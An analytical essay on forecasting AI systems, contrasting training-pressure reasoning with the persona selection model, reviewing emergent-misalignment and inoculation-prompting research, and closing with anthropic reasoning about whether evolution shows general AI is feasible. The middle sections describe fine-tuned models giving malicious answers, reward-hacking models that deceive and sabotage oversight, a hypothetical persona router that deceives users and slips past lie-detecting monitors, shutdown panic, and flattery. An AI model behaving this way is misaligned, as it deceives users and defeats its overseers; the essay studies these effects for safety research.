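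Karpathy starts with what shaped animals. Having to keep a body alive in a dangerous world gives an animal a continuous sense of self and a drive for self-preservation. Natural selection adds drives for power, status and reproduction, and innate reactions such as fear, anger and disgust. Living in groups makes animals devote a lot of brainpower to understanding one another and forming alliances. The need to explore gives them curiosity and play.

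A language model gets most of its training signal from imitating human text, which makes it a "shape shifter" that can mimic any part of that text. Reinforcement learning then adds a tendency to guess how a task is really scored and to collect the reward. Companies also test versions of a model on large numbers of users and favour the ones that keep people coming back, which encourages flattery.

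The same reasoning applies to abilities. Evolution pushes animals towards all-round competence because an animal that fails at a vital task dies. A language model isn't eliminated for failing to count the r's in "strawberry", so Karpathy expects its abilities to be much more jagged than an animal's, with peaks and gaps that depend on the details of its training.

He also mentions differences in hardware, learning algorithm and use, since a brain learns continuously while a model starts each conversation from the same fixed weights. But he thinks the objective matters most, because it determines where a system ends up as optimisation continues. He calls language models humanity's "first contact" with non-animal intelligence, but admits that the contact is confusing because the models are trained on human writing.

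This is a good derivation of the kind the previous section described, but it doesn't give the relative strength of the pressures. By Karpathy's count, most of the training signal is imitation of people. A forecaster therefore needs to know what forms inside a network when it is trained to imitate people.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues named this answer and collected the evidence for it, but they don't claim it is original. Several researchers had developed it since 2022. It begins with the observation that predicting text often requires predicting people. In one of their examples, Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue this story plausibly, a network has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. The same is true of a politician's speech or an argument on a forum. By the end of pretraining, the network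 can write like a vast range of characters, including real people, fictional people and AIs from science fiction. Marks and colleagues call these characters *personas*.

A network that has only been through pretraining, known as a base model, can serve as a crude assistant. A developer writes the beginning of a conversation between a user and an assistant, and the network continues it. In one early version, the developers first showed the network fourteen sample conversations in which the assistant was helpful. This didn't change the network's weights, but it made a helpful reply the most likely continuation.

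Post-training then adjusts the weights so that the assistant's replies match what the developers want. According to the persona model, this mostly changes which character the network portrays. Each training example acts as evidence about who the assistant is, and the probabilities change roughly as they would under Bayes' rule:

P(character | example) ∝ P(character) × P(example | character)

Suppose, for illustration, that a network starts with three possible characters for the assistant, and developers train it on code containing security holes that nobody asked for.

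| | Careful | Careless | Malicious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability before training | 0.95 | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| Chance of leaving such a hole | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Probability after one example | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| Probability after three examples | 0.001 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

After one example of code with a security hole, the programmer is almost as likely to be careless as careful. After three, malice is the most likely explanation, because a saboteur leaves such holes more reliably than a careless programmer does. A malicious character would be malicious outside of code too, so the persona model predicts that the training will also change answers to questions unrelated to programming.

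The formula predicts the direction of the change but is a poor guide to its size. It implies that the assistant would almost certainly be a villain after a few dozen examples, whereas models trained on thousands of examples of insecure code still give harmless answers most of the time.

A forecaster who wants to predict what an AI system will do should therefore ask what the assistant character would do. Marks and colleagues distinguish this character from the network that produces it. They think it is risky to attribute beliefs and goals to the network but sensible to attribute them to the character, much as people discuss Hamlet's motives without thinking that the printed play has motives.

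They allow for much that the character doesn't explain. Post-training can teach new skills, such as the exact format for operating a software tool. The assistant is a spread of possible characters, so a prompt containing many examples of an assistant obeying harmful requests can shift it towards obedience. The network can also drop the character. When researchers asked a chatbot to repeat one word over and over, its output eventually degenerated into something like raw pretraining text.

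### Bad code and bad character

The best-known evidence for the persona model is *emergent misalignment*, which Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model a little further, using 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with a reply that contained a security hole. The resulting model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

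Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it. They generated bad advice in response to 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. They asked each fine-tuned model 44 test questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Their grader counted answers as misaligned only if they showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts; a wish for more power did not count.

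Training on each set of bad advice caused broad misalignment, but training on the matching good advice did not. A model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. The bad advice affected models without safety training about as much as models with it.

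A follow-up experiment with reinforcement learning further supports the persona model. A model fine-tuned on 6,000 written answers could pick up a bad attitude from their wording, so Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3-mini using only a score that favored wrong answers. Misalignment still spread. They suggest that broad misalignment is "easy to specify" because the training draws on something the network already represents. In their written reasoning, these models sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona or to characters that internet users had invented to get around ChatGPT's rules.

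One can object that the persona model would have explained the opposite result just as well. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers, not saboteurs, so if the fine-tuned models had stayed polite, a supporter could have said that the assistant had become a bad programmer.

The table above helps show how far this objection goes. If a careless programmer is as likely as a saboteur to leave a security hole, the training can't distinguish them. Carelessness then stays nine times as probable as malice, and the probability of malice never rises above 0.10, which is still twenty times its starting value. So the persona model predicts some increase in malice whenever malicious people write insecure code more often than careful people do, but not how large the increase will be. Ordinary carelessness is also a less natural explanation for the training examples, because the model fills in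 only a few lines of a template and those lines always contain a hole.

But the objection is right that explaining a result afterwards is easier than forecasting it. More experiments of different kinds help with this problem. Marks and colleagues describe a model that developers trained to use outdated names for birds. It then answered other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, claiming for example that the United States had 38 states. Hardly anyone alive today uses the old names, so a null result would have counted against the persona model.

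### Changing what the training implies

If training on insecure code makes a model broadly misaligned because of what the code implies about the assistant, then a good reason for writing the code should prevent the misalignment. Betley and colleagues found that when the user's message said the code was for teaching, the model learned to write it without becoming broadly misaligned.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, turned this into a general technique. They put a short instruction asking for the bad trait before each training example and removed it before testing. Most of the experiments used GPT-4.1. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" nearly eliminated the spread from insecure code, from examples of cheating on tasks, and from a third set described below, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour in each case. A similar control instruction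 that described a model writing code but did not mention the flaws gave no protection.

Tan and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't need characters. The instruction makes the training examples less surprising, so there is less pressure on the network to change its behaviour in general. As evidence, they trained models on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" came before each example, the models learned to use capitals but kept answering in English. This suggests that the mechanism is broader than character, although a persona theorist can call speaking Spanish a trait. The persona model may be a special case that holds when an example is surprising because of the kind of person who would write it.

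Some of their other results fit the persona model badly. The third set, which consisted of harmless but odd tastes such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, also caused misalignment, while popular tastes didn't. Perhaps the network associates strange tastes with contrarian or hostile people, but few forecasters would have predicted that. Wording also mattered more than it should have. Instructions containing "malicious" worked almost perfectly, while "You are evil" was much less effective.

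Their experiment on *subliminal learning* is even harder to explain through character. They told GPT-4.1 to love owls, had it write roughly 30,000 lists of random numbers, and trained another copy on the lists. This training raised the rate at which the copy named the owl as its favourite animal from about 10% to 25%, though no human reader could infer a love of owls from the numbers. An instruction to hate owls prevented the effect, but an instruction to love birds did not, so the training seems to have strengthened the word "owl" rather than a bird-loving character.

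The protection is also incomplete. A model trained with the teaching explanation ordinarily behaves well, but it gives misaligned answers a small fraction of the time when the prompt mentions a class on cybersecurity. The model without this training shows no misalignment with the same prompt. In terms of the persona model, the trained model can still take on the bad character, and the training has tied that character to a particular setting.

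### What post-training keeps from pretraining

Under the persona model, post-training mostly reuses mechanisms that pretraining built. Wang and colleagues looked for this reuse with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many *features*, only a few of which are active at any moment. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as sarcasm. They trained the autoencoder on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data, then compared the model's features before and after fine-tuning on bad advice.

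Wang and colleagues picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, out of 2.1 million. They strengthened or weakened each one to see what it did, and narrowed the list to ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The most powerful one, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds in pretraining documents mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the ordinary GPT-4o made the model talk like a comically evil character, and weakening it in misaligned models made them behave better. Several of the others respond to sarcasm.

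This is stronger evidence than the behaviour alone, because the researchers intervened on the feature and saw the behaviour change. The feature also had some predictive use. When only 5% of the training examples were bad, it was already more active, although the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on only 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to about 0.1%, which suggests that the model had largely kept its helpful character.

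Later work found the same continuity in character traits and emotion. *Persona vectors* are directions in a network's internal activity that correspond to character traits. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) shows that these directions form early in pretraining, and that adding an early one to the finished model's activity still brings out the same trait. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that a simple classifier applied to a network's internal activity could detect emotional content as accurately in base models as in post-trained ones.

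These studies show that old features survive, but they don't rule out important additions. Marks and colleagues cite work that found features specific to post-trained models, though in one setting these made up less than 1% of the total. Even a small fraction could matter a great deal, since the new features often concern things like refusals. Marks and colleagues also point out that features inherited from human text may be easier for people to interpret than features learned from scratch, in which case researchers would find more of them even if both kinds were common.

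OpenAI's later paper *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined features that had become weaker in misaligned models, and found several that could restore good behaviour when strengthened. Many of these features caused little misalignment when weakened in the original model. Emergent misalignment therefore seems to involve losing part of the helpful character as well as gaining a bad one. We would expect both from Bayes' rule, since evidence for a malicious assistant is also evidence against a careful one.

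A more direct test would be to see how much we can predict about a post-trained model from its base model alone. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) sets out this test and notes that, under the persona model, the answer should be "a lot", or in its strongest form, everything. It proposes trying the test on subliminal learning, which is a good choice because the owl experiment is one of the cases where the persona model seems most likely to fail.

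### Behaviour that doesn't look human

Many things that assistants do are easier to explain if the assistants draw on human characters. Marks and colleagues report that a Claude model, asked why humans crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology". Another, running a vending machine business, told a customer that it would deliver products in person wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers began a model's reasoning with an unfinished sentence about its secret goal, the model completed it with making paperclips, the standard example of a misaligned goal in stories about AI. Post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded any of these responses. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, concludes that human-like behaviour "appears to be the default" and not something developers have to instil.

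Assistants also make mistakes that people would be unlikely to make. Some that can do advanced mathematics have claimed that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. One Claude model correctly worked out that 3 + 5 = 8, said this was wrong, and then corrected itself. Researchers have found strings of near-gibberish that make models obey harmful requests.

Marks and colleagues reply that a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water may have a character say "water boils at 50°C". The mistake shows the novelist's limits and reveals nothing about the character. In the same way, a network may portray a competent assistant badly. They conclude that the persona model predicts human-like intentions, but that the network's abilities limit how well the assistant carries them out.

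The reply is reasonable, but if every inhuman mistake counts as bad acting, no mistake can be evidence against the persona model. The model then becomes a theory of what assistants are disposed to do, and is almost no help in forecasting what they will be able to do. Karpathy's list of pressures is the better guide to their abilities.

### Whether anything else has goals

Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains. They describe a range of views. At one end, the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature wearing a human mask. It has its own goals and plays the assistant only as long as that serves them. At the other end, the network is like an operating system or a simulation engine that runs the character, and all the goals belong to the character.

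An intermediate view is that post-training might create a simple *router*, a mechanism that chooses which persona to portray. If developers rewarded a system for keeping users engaged, the network could learn to estimate whether a user is getting bored and, if so, switch personas. The system as a whole would then act as if it wanted to keep the user talking, even though none of the personas wanted to.

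A router could deceive users even if none of its characters lied. Suppose developers train a system to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The network could portray a well-informed character who pretends not to know. Or, whenever the subject comes up, it could switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 and who truthfully denies knowing about them. In the second case, interviewing either the usual character or its replacement would reveal no dishonesty, and a monitor that looks for the internal signs of a lying character might also miss the deception.

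Marks and colleagues give two reasons to think that the character explains most of an assistant's behaviour. First, post-training may mainly draw out abilities that pretraining already supplied. The studies they cite give mixed evidence for this. Language models had difficulty learning unfamiliar encryption schemes, but small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles seem to have gained new ability. Second, reusing personas is an easy way to fit the training, and learning tends to adapt what is already there, as evolution turned one pattern of forelimb bones into arms, flippers and wings. However, networks that start from random weights have learned superhuman chess and Go through reinforcement learning alone, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't require a persona.

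One experiment by Marks and colleagues rules out the simplest version of the operating-system view. They wrote a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a probability puzzle, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers, and planning to poison a city's water supply, which it avoids. They ended the message just before the result. The network continued it with the outcome leading to the puzzle 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. Over fifty variations, the base model usually gave each outcome about an even chance. The assistant's preferences affected how the network predicted the user's words, so the post-trained network is more than a neutral predictor of text. They show that each of the other views can account for this, as can a looser version of the operating-system view.

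An online commentary, *are we aligning the model or just its mask*, judges that current models probably lie somewhere between the two extremes. That seems right, but nobody yet has a good way to measure where a given model lies.

### Where the two accounts make different predictions

The table below applies each account to four situations. The predictions are inferences from the accounts, and neither Karpathy nor Marks and colleagues present them in this form.

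| Situation | Reasoning from pressures | Reasoning from characters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training rewards cheating on tasks | More cheating wherever a scorer is easy to fool | More dishonesty in general, because cheats also lie |
| Someone threatens to shut the system down | Little reaction, because nothing selected it for survival | Fear or resistance, if the character would show it |
| Users reward flattery | More flattery | More flattery, and other habits of insincere people |
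| Rewards make up a growing share of training | Behaviour moves away from human patterns | Behaviour stays human-like while some character fits the rewards |

Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on real coding problems and found more deception and more sabotage of human oversight, but no broad misalignment. The toxic persona feature still became more active. This is closer to what reasoning from characters predicts, though the misbehavior spread less widely than it did after training on bad advice.

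The evidence on shutdown favours characters more clearly. Marks and colleagues report that a threat of shutdown activated a panic feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that is also active in descriptions of panicking people. This doesn't refute Karpathy's account, since his shape shifter would imitate panic too. But a forecaster who read only his lists, which include self-preservation for animals but not for language models, would probably have made the wrong prediction.

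Less is known about what happens as training relies more on rewards. Another result from Wang and colleagues suggests that a model's starting character matters. Reinforcement learning with bad rewards produced substantially stronger misalignment in a version of o3-mini without safety training than in the ordinary version. They didn't see this difference when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on written examples. Reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already does some of the time, so there is less bad behaviour to strengthen in a model that seldom misbehaves.

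Marks and colleagues expect the persona model to weaken if post-training grows large enough to teach many new abilities, or if it takes place in settings very unlike human conversation, such as running hundreds of factories at once. They saw no sign of weakening during 2025, when developers expanded post-training considerably. They also note that each generation of models learns from text about earlier AI assistants, so later models may build on a character that is no longer quite human.

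The model could fail even if no alien agent replaces the persona, because rewards could gradually change the character until it resembles nobody in the training text. For example, the character might still value honesty but take "honest" to mean "not provably false", if that earned more reward. A forecaster who looks only for a sudden change of character would miss this.

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that a human-like persona wouldn't grow into a superintelligence the way humans would, so it wouldn't end up with the values humans would reach. This can be true even if the persona model describes today's assistants perfectly. The argument is a good reason not to assume that the persona model extends to superintelligence, but it is weaker for the first general AI, which may be much closer to present systems.

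### The abilities of late-2026 systems

In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Alpöge said he guided the approach until Claude far outpaced him near the end (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

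The same month, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). It had language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

Language models have done worse at judging research. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had models choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026), two scored near chance and one scored below it.

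A model guessing at random on the 92 pairs would get 46 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.8. The earlier best score of 60%, or about 55 right, is less than two standard deviations above that average. A score slightly below chance is also compatible with guessing, and doesn't show that a model prefers bad proposals. The safer conclusion is that models had little of this skill in August and that newer ones haven't clearly gained any.

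Karpathy's reasoning predicts this pattern quite well. A computer can check a proof, so developers can reward success in mathematics millions of times. Nobody can quickly check whether a safety proposal is any good, and human text contains little about how to move a particular body from moment to moment. The persona model has trouble explaining the pattern if it is treated as a theory of abilities, since a person who could prove the Riemann hypothesis would probably judge research better than chance, although a mathematician with no background in AI safety might not do much better. The results also come from different systems, as Claude found the proof, while GPT-6.2 Astra achieved the robot score and the poor result on proposals.

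The humanoid result should make forecasters cautious about the gaps in particular. A general-purpose language model already succeeds at controlling a simulated body more often than not. Because simulators can score attempts automatically, the same reasoning from training pressures implies that the gap in controlling a simulated body should close faster than the one in judging research. That reasoning will have been wrong if, by the end of 2027, models are good at judging proposals but still fail at most tasks with a simulated body.

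A forecaster can predict dispositions on the language-model route by considering two cases, one where the assistant's character explains most of the system's behaviour and one where the rewards do. Suppose that interviewing the assistant and examining its persona features would have an 80% chance of giving warning of a general AI's first serious misbehaviour in the first case, and a 20% chance in the second. If the first case has a probability of 0.7, the overall chance of warning is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. If heavy reinforcement learning lowers the probability of the first case to 0.4, the chance of warning falls to 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44. Evidence for lowering it would include misbehaviour that doesn't show up in persona features, and base models that become steadily worse at predicting what their post-trained versions do.

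## What a single example of high intelligence can show

Predictions about language models can draw on the human text that goes into them. For a general AI built by some other method, forecasters often fall back on the human case alone: people are highly intelligent, and people want status and fear death, so a highly intelligent machine probably would too. How much this reasoning is worth depends on what one example can show, and that is different for each of these questions:

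1. Is high intelligence possible?
2. How hard is it to produce?
3. What is it typically like?
4. How much does it vary?

Humans show that high intelligence is physically possible, since ordinary physical processes produced them from simple organisms. Birds showed in the same way that something heavier than air could fly.

On variation, one example shows nothing at all. Statisticians usually estimate how much a quantity varies with the sample variance, which adds up the squared distances of the examples from their average and divides by one less than the number of examples:

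s² = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1)

Sample variance is the sum of squared differences from the average, divided by n − 1. With one example, the average is the example itself, so both the sum and n − 1 are 0, and 0/0 has no value. Dividing by n instead gives 0/1 = 0, but a single example of anything would give the same result, so it isn't evidence that minds don't vary.

The eight billion people alive today count as only one example of high intelligence, because they share the same ancestors and the same basic brain. The differences between them show only how much minds of one kind vary. Similarly, someone who measured every oak in a forest would know a lot about oaks but not how different other trees might be.

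One example gives a best guess about what is typical, but no margin of error. Suppose humans score 6 on some scale of willingness to take risks. If high intelligences usually differ from their average by about 1 point, the average is probably between 4 and 8, but if they usually differ by about 100 points, it could easily be 100 points away from 6. The forecaster has to estimate this spread from some other source.

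A single observation is more informative if it could easily have turned out otherwise. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, describes a die that may be fair or have one of three degrees of bias. The chance of rolling a 6 is 1/6 with the fair die and 1/20 with the most biased one. If all four possibilities start out equally likely, one roll of 6 raises the probability that the die is fair from 25% to 39% and lowers the probability of the strongest bias to 12%. But if someone rolls the die out of sight until a 6 comes up and then announces the 6, all four probabilities stay at 25%, because every version of the die would lead to the same announcement.

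### Narrow and Wide

A forecaster gives even odds to two hypotheses about the high intelligences that exist anywhere. Under Narrow, all of them resemble ours. Under Wide, one in a thousand does. The forecaster then observes that the only known example, human intelligence, resembles ours.

If humanity were a random draw from all high intelligences, the chance of drawing one like ours would be 1 on Narrow and 0.001 on Wide. Bayes' rule would then give:

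P(Narrow) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.001) = 0.999

One observation seems to have made the forecaster 99.9% sure that every high intelligence is like us. But nobody drew humanity at random. We started from ourselves because we are the ones asking, and we would resemble ourselves on either hypothesis. If Wide is true and minds come in a thousand equally common kinds, any kind that wonders about the matter will start from itself and find a perfect match. The likelihood is therefore 1 on both hypotheses:

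P(Narrow) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5

The odds stay even. This is an *observation selection effect*, a bias that arises because some facts must be true for anyone to exist to observe them.

*Beyond Mediocrity* (Balbi and Lingam, 2023) illustrates the effect with an urn of red and white balls in unknown proportions. If someone draws one ball and it is white, you can reasonably guess that many of the balls are white. But suppose you are asleep while someone draws ball after ball, and they wake you only when a white one comes up. You will then see a white ball whether the urn contains one or a million, so you learn only that there is at least one.

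Some statisticians still defend a version of the random draw. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, imagine a woman called Alice who was born in Wales and has spent her life in a prison cell. She knows that Wales and the USA exist, but not how many people live in either. At first she considers every possible Welsh share of the combined population equally likely, so she gives Wales a 1/2 chance of being the larger country. Taking her own birthplace into account raises that chance to 3/4. She is wrong about Wales, and somebody born in Monaco would make the same mistake, but this is bad luck. Most people come from populous countries, so most people who reason like Alice will shift their estimates in the right direction.

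Applied to minds, this suggests that our own kind is probably more common than we would otherwise have thought. But it doesn't justify the 99.9%, because Alice asked about the share of one particular country, whereas Narrow and Wide are about variety. Suppose we number the thousand kinds of mind and ours is kind 412. Narrow then has a thousand versions, one for each kind that all minds might belong to. We have no reason to prefer any of them, so each starts with a probability of 0.5/1000 = 0.0005. Observing a mind of kind 412 eliminates 999 versions and raises the remaining one from 0.0005 to 0.5. Wide also stays at 0.5. One example therefore shows which kind all minds belong to if there is only one kind, but it can't show whether there is only one.

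The 99.9% figure would be right if somebody had singled out kind 412 without looking at people. A theory might make this possible. If economic reasoning implies that agents with almost any goal will protect themselves, then finding self-protection in humans does support the theory, because humans could have turned out not to protect themselves.

A forecaster can also learn a little about a single trait, as Alice did about Wales. For example, if every possible share of status-seekers among high intelligences is equally likely beforehand, one example that competes for status raises the expected share from 1/2 to 2/3. This works only if a mind without the trait could still ask the question, which rules out traits such as the ability to reason. The forecaster also must not have picked the trait because people have it, which is hard to avoid because nearly every list of mental traits describes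 humans.

### When we may assume that we are typical

The *principle of mediocrity* is the assumption that our situation is nothing special and can be treated as a random sample from some suitable set. Balbi and Lingam find it sound for some purposes, such as the cosmological assumption that the universe looks much the same on average from anywhere, but shaky when the presence of observers depends on the thing in question.

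They also point out that the principle means little until someone specifies which situation is typical of what. The Earth might be a typical planet, a typical planet with life, or a typical home of intelligent beings. If humans are the only intelligent species in the galaxy, we are trivially typical of intelligent species there. Even when the question is clear, the principle can lead to a wrong answer. An astronomer who knew only the Sun might guess that most stars resemble it, but red dwarfs are more common and live longer.

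Brewer and colleagues partly answer the question of which set to choose. They show that Alice reaches compatible conclusions about Wales whether she compares herself with the people of Wales and the USA or with those of the United Kingdom and North America, as long as she uses proportions rather than total numbers. The set only has to be at least as large as the one she is asking about. But they also note that a random observer isn't the same as a random civilisation. An observer is more likely to belong to a civilisation with a trillion members than to one with a thousand, so even a fair draw of observers would favour populous kinds of mind over the kinds that arise most often.

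The human case gives a forecaster limited evidence about artificial general intelligence, because even if humans are typical of the observers that natural selection produced, a machine built by engineers would not be one of them.

### One inhabited planet

Astrobiologists have the same problem with life. They know of one inhabited planet and want to know how many others there are. The physicist Brandon Carter worked out the selection effect in 1983, and Walker's *Origins of Life* (2017) gives a simple version of his argument. The probability that the first planet we examine has life is 1 whether life is common or rare, because it is the planet we live on. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and observing life on Earth leaves the prior odds unchanged.

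Brewer and colleagues agree, but add that our existence is evidence against very small chances of observers arising at a suitable site. If the universe has N such sites and the chance at each is far below 1/N, observers probably wouldn't exist anywhere. With a million sites, our existence is evidence against a chance well below one in a million, but it hardly helps distinguish one in a thousand from near certainty.

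Researchers hoped to learn more from the date when life began. Life appeared within a few hundred million years of the Earth becoming habitable, which seems quick, so perhaps it arises easily. Spiegel and Turner (2011) tested this argument in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*. They noted that evolution took nearly 4 billion years to produce creatures who could ask how easily life arises. If evolution always takes about that long, a planet as old as ours where life started late would not yet have such creatures.

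The likelihood ratio between a high rate of life arising and a very low one is roughly the time within which life had to start for us to be here by now, divided by the longest time it may have taken to start. Both times are measured from when the Earth could first support life.

| Assumptions | Time within which life had to start | Longest time it may have taken | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
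| Cautious | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Optimistic | 3.0 | 0.2 | 15 |
| Hypothetical | 3.0 | 0.01 | 300 |

Only the hypothetical case would be decisive, and there is no direct evidence that life began within 10 million years. With ratios like the other two, the answer depends mostly on the prior. When Spiegel and Turner assumed that all rates were equally likely, life came out as common, and when they assumed that all average waiting times were equally likely, it came out as rare. The evidence made almost no difference in either case. They preferred a prior that gives equal weight to each order of magnitude, which under optimistic assumptions left a 12% chance that life arises less than once per billion years. They also found that Lineweaver and Davis's earlier conclusion that life is probably common came mostly from an unstated prior.

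Balbi and Lingam found the same sensitivity when they calculated how low the chance of life on a habitable planet could be. Taking our existence into account hardly changed the views of optimists or pessimists. Someone with no view about the order of magnitude did learn something, but how much depended on the number of habitable planets in the galaxy. With 10 such planets, the chance is very probably above 1.5%, but with 10,000 the lower limit falls to about 0.005%. A larger number of planets therefore makes a lower chance compatible with our existence, rather than making life more likely to be common, as many people assume.

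Kipping (2020), in *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival*, improved the method by estimating both the rate at which life arises and the speed of evolution, instead of fixing the speed of evolution in advance as Spiegel and Turner had. He found that the odds that life arises quickly have a lower limit, whatever the speed of evolution. When the earliest evidence of life is old enough, the limit is T/2t, where T is how long the Earth stays habitable and t is how long that evidence took to appear. If T is 5.304 billion years and t is 0.304 billion, as disputed carbon evidence suggests, the odds are at least 5.304/0.608, or about 9 to 1. Using undisputed microfossils instead lowers the limit to about 3 to 1. In *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (2025), he used a new estimate that the last common ancestor of all living things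 lived 4.2 billion years ago, which raised the limit to 13 to 1.

Kipping's result for intelligence is much weaker and points in the opposite direction. Humans arrived about 4.4 billion years into a habitable period of 5.3 billion, which fits a slow process slightly better than an average over all possible speeds. He puts the odds that intelligence would rarely emerge again at 3 to 2, which is a 60% probability for someone who began with even odds. This applies only to rerunning the history of the Earth, so it isn't direct evidence about other planets, and it is even less relevant to engineers. The updated paper gives no new odds for intelligence.

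*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (Whitmire, 2025) challenges Carter's argument most directly. Whitmire agrees that we already know we exist, but denies that this makes the likelihoods equal. When a coin has come up heads three times, we still judge whether it is fair by asking how probable three heads were before the tosses. He applies the same reasoning to a person's conception. Suppose the chance of conceiving in a year is 85% without contraception and 1% with it. If your parents were equally likely to have used it or not, your existence makes it 99% probable that they didn't. He then applies this reasoning to life on Earth and concludes that the probability that life arises easily is above 91%.

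His conception example works for a reason that doesn't carry over to planets. The same world contains couples who use contraception and couples who don't, so most people who exist have parents who weren't using any. Carter's hypotheses concern the whole universe, where life arises either easily everywhere or with difficulty everywhere. The corresponding case would be a choice between a world in which every couple uses contraception and a world in which none does. Both worlds would contain people who could ask which one they were in. Whether those people should favour the more crowded world is a disputed question about how observers should reason, and a well-known argument about AI depends on the answer.

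### The evolutionary argument for AI

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes a common argument that general AI is feasible because evolution produced human intelligence, and engineers working on purpose should be able to do so more efficiently. Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers have both made similar arguments. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, examine the argument in detail and find that it is actually two arguments.

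According to the *argument from problem difficulty*, evolution is evidence that intelligence isn't too hard to create. If a blind process could do it, clever engineers probably can too, by whatever method they like. The *argument from evolutionary algorithms* is that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat the relevant part of natural selection, and that doing so would produce intelligence again.

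Both arguments assume that it wasn't extremely hard for evolution to produce human intelligence. To test this assumption, Shulman and Bostrom compare two scenarios. In Non-hard Intelligence, there are many simple, easily found algorithms for intelligence, a smooth path leads from primitive nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life produce human-level intelligence. In Hard Intelligence, workable algorithms are rare and there is no smooth path, so only one in 10^1000 planets with life does. In either scenario, every civilisation will find that evolution produced intelligence on its own planet.

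The argument from problem difficulty also assumes that engineers can do what evolution did. They might lack the time or insight, even if the task was manageable for evolution. Shulman and Bostrom note that optimism about engineers must rest on other evidence, and that someone optimistic enough wouldn't need the evolutionary argument at all. The assumption looks much more plausible now than it did in 2012, since language models have solved long-standing problems in mathematics.

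### Two rules for observers

Whether our existence favours Non-hard Intelligence depends on which of two rules we adopt. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, observers should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in their reference class, the group they compare themselves with. Under the *self-indication assumption*, they should also treat their own existence as favouring hypotheses on which many observers exist, other things being equal.

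Shulman and Bostrom explain the difference with a coin toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if tails, each in a numbered room. You learn that your room is one of the first ten.

- With self-sampling alone, heads and tails are equally likely until you learn your room number. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1% of people are after tails, so the probability of heads becomes 1/(1 + 0.01) = 100/101, or about 99%.
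- With self-indication added, tails is 100 times as likely as heads at first, because it creates 100 times as many people. Learning your room number makes heads 100 times more likely relative to tails, and the two effects cancel out, which leaves even odds.

For evolution, suppose the reference class is all evolved intelligent beings. With self-sampling alone, our existence favours neither Hard nor Non-hard Intelligence, as Carter concluded, because in either scenario every member of the class comes from a planet where intelligence evolved. With self-indication, someone who began with even odds should consider Non-hard Intelligence 10^1000 times as likely as Hard Intelligence, because it implies 10^1000 times as many planets with beings like us.

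Self-indication would rescue the evolutionary argument, but few people would accept all its other implications. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even if all other evidence made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times as probable as the alternative, a follower of the rule should still bet ten billion dollars against one cent that intelligence isn't hard to evolve. A follower who gives any nonzero probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us would also have to become certain of it. Some philosophers accept these consequences, but a rule that can overwhelm any evidence isn't much use to a forecaster who wants to learn from evidence.

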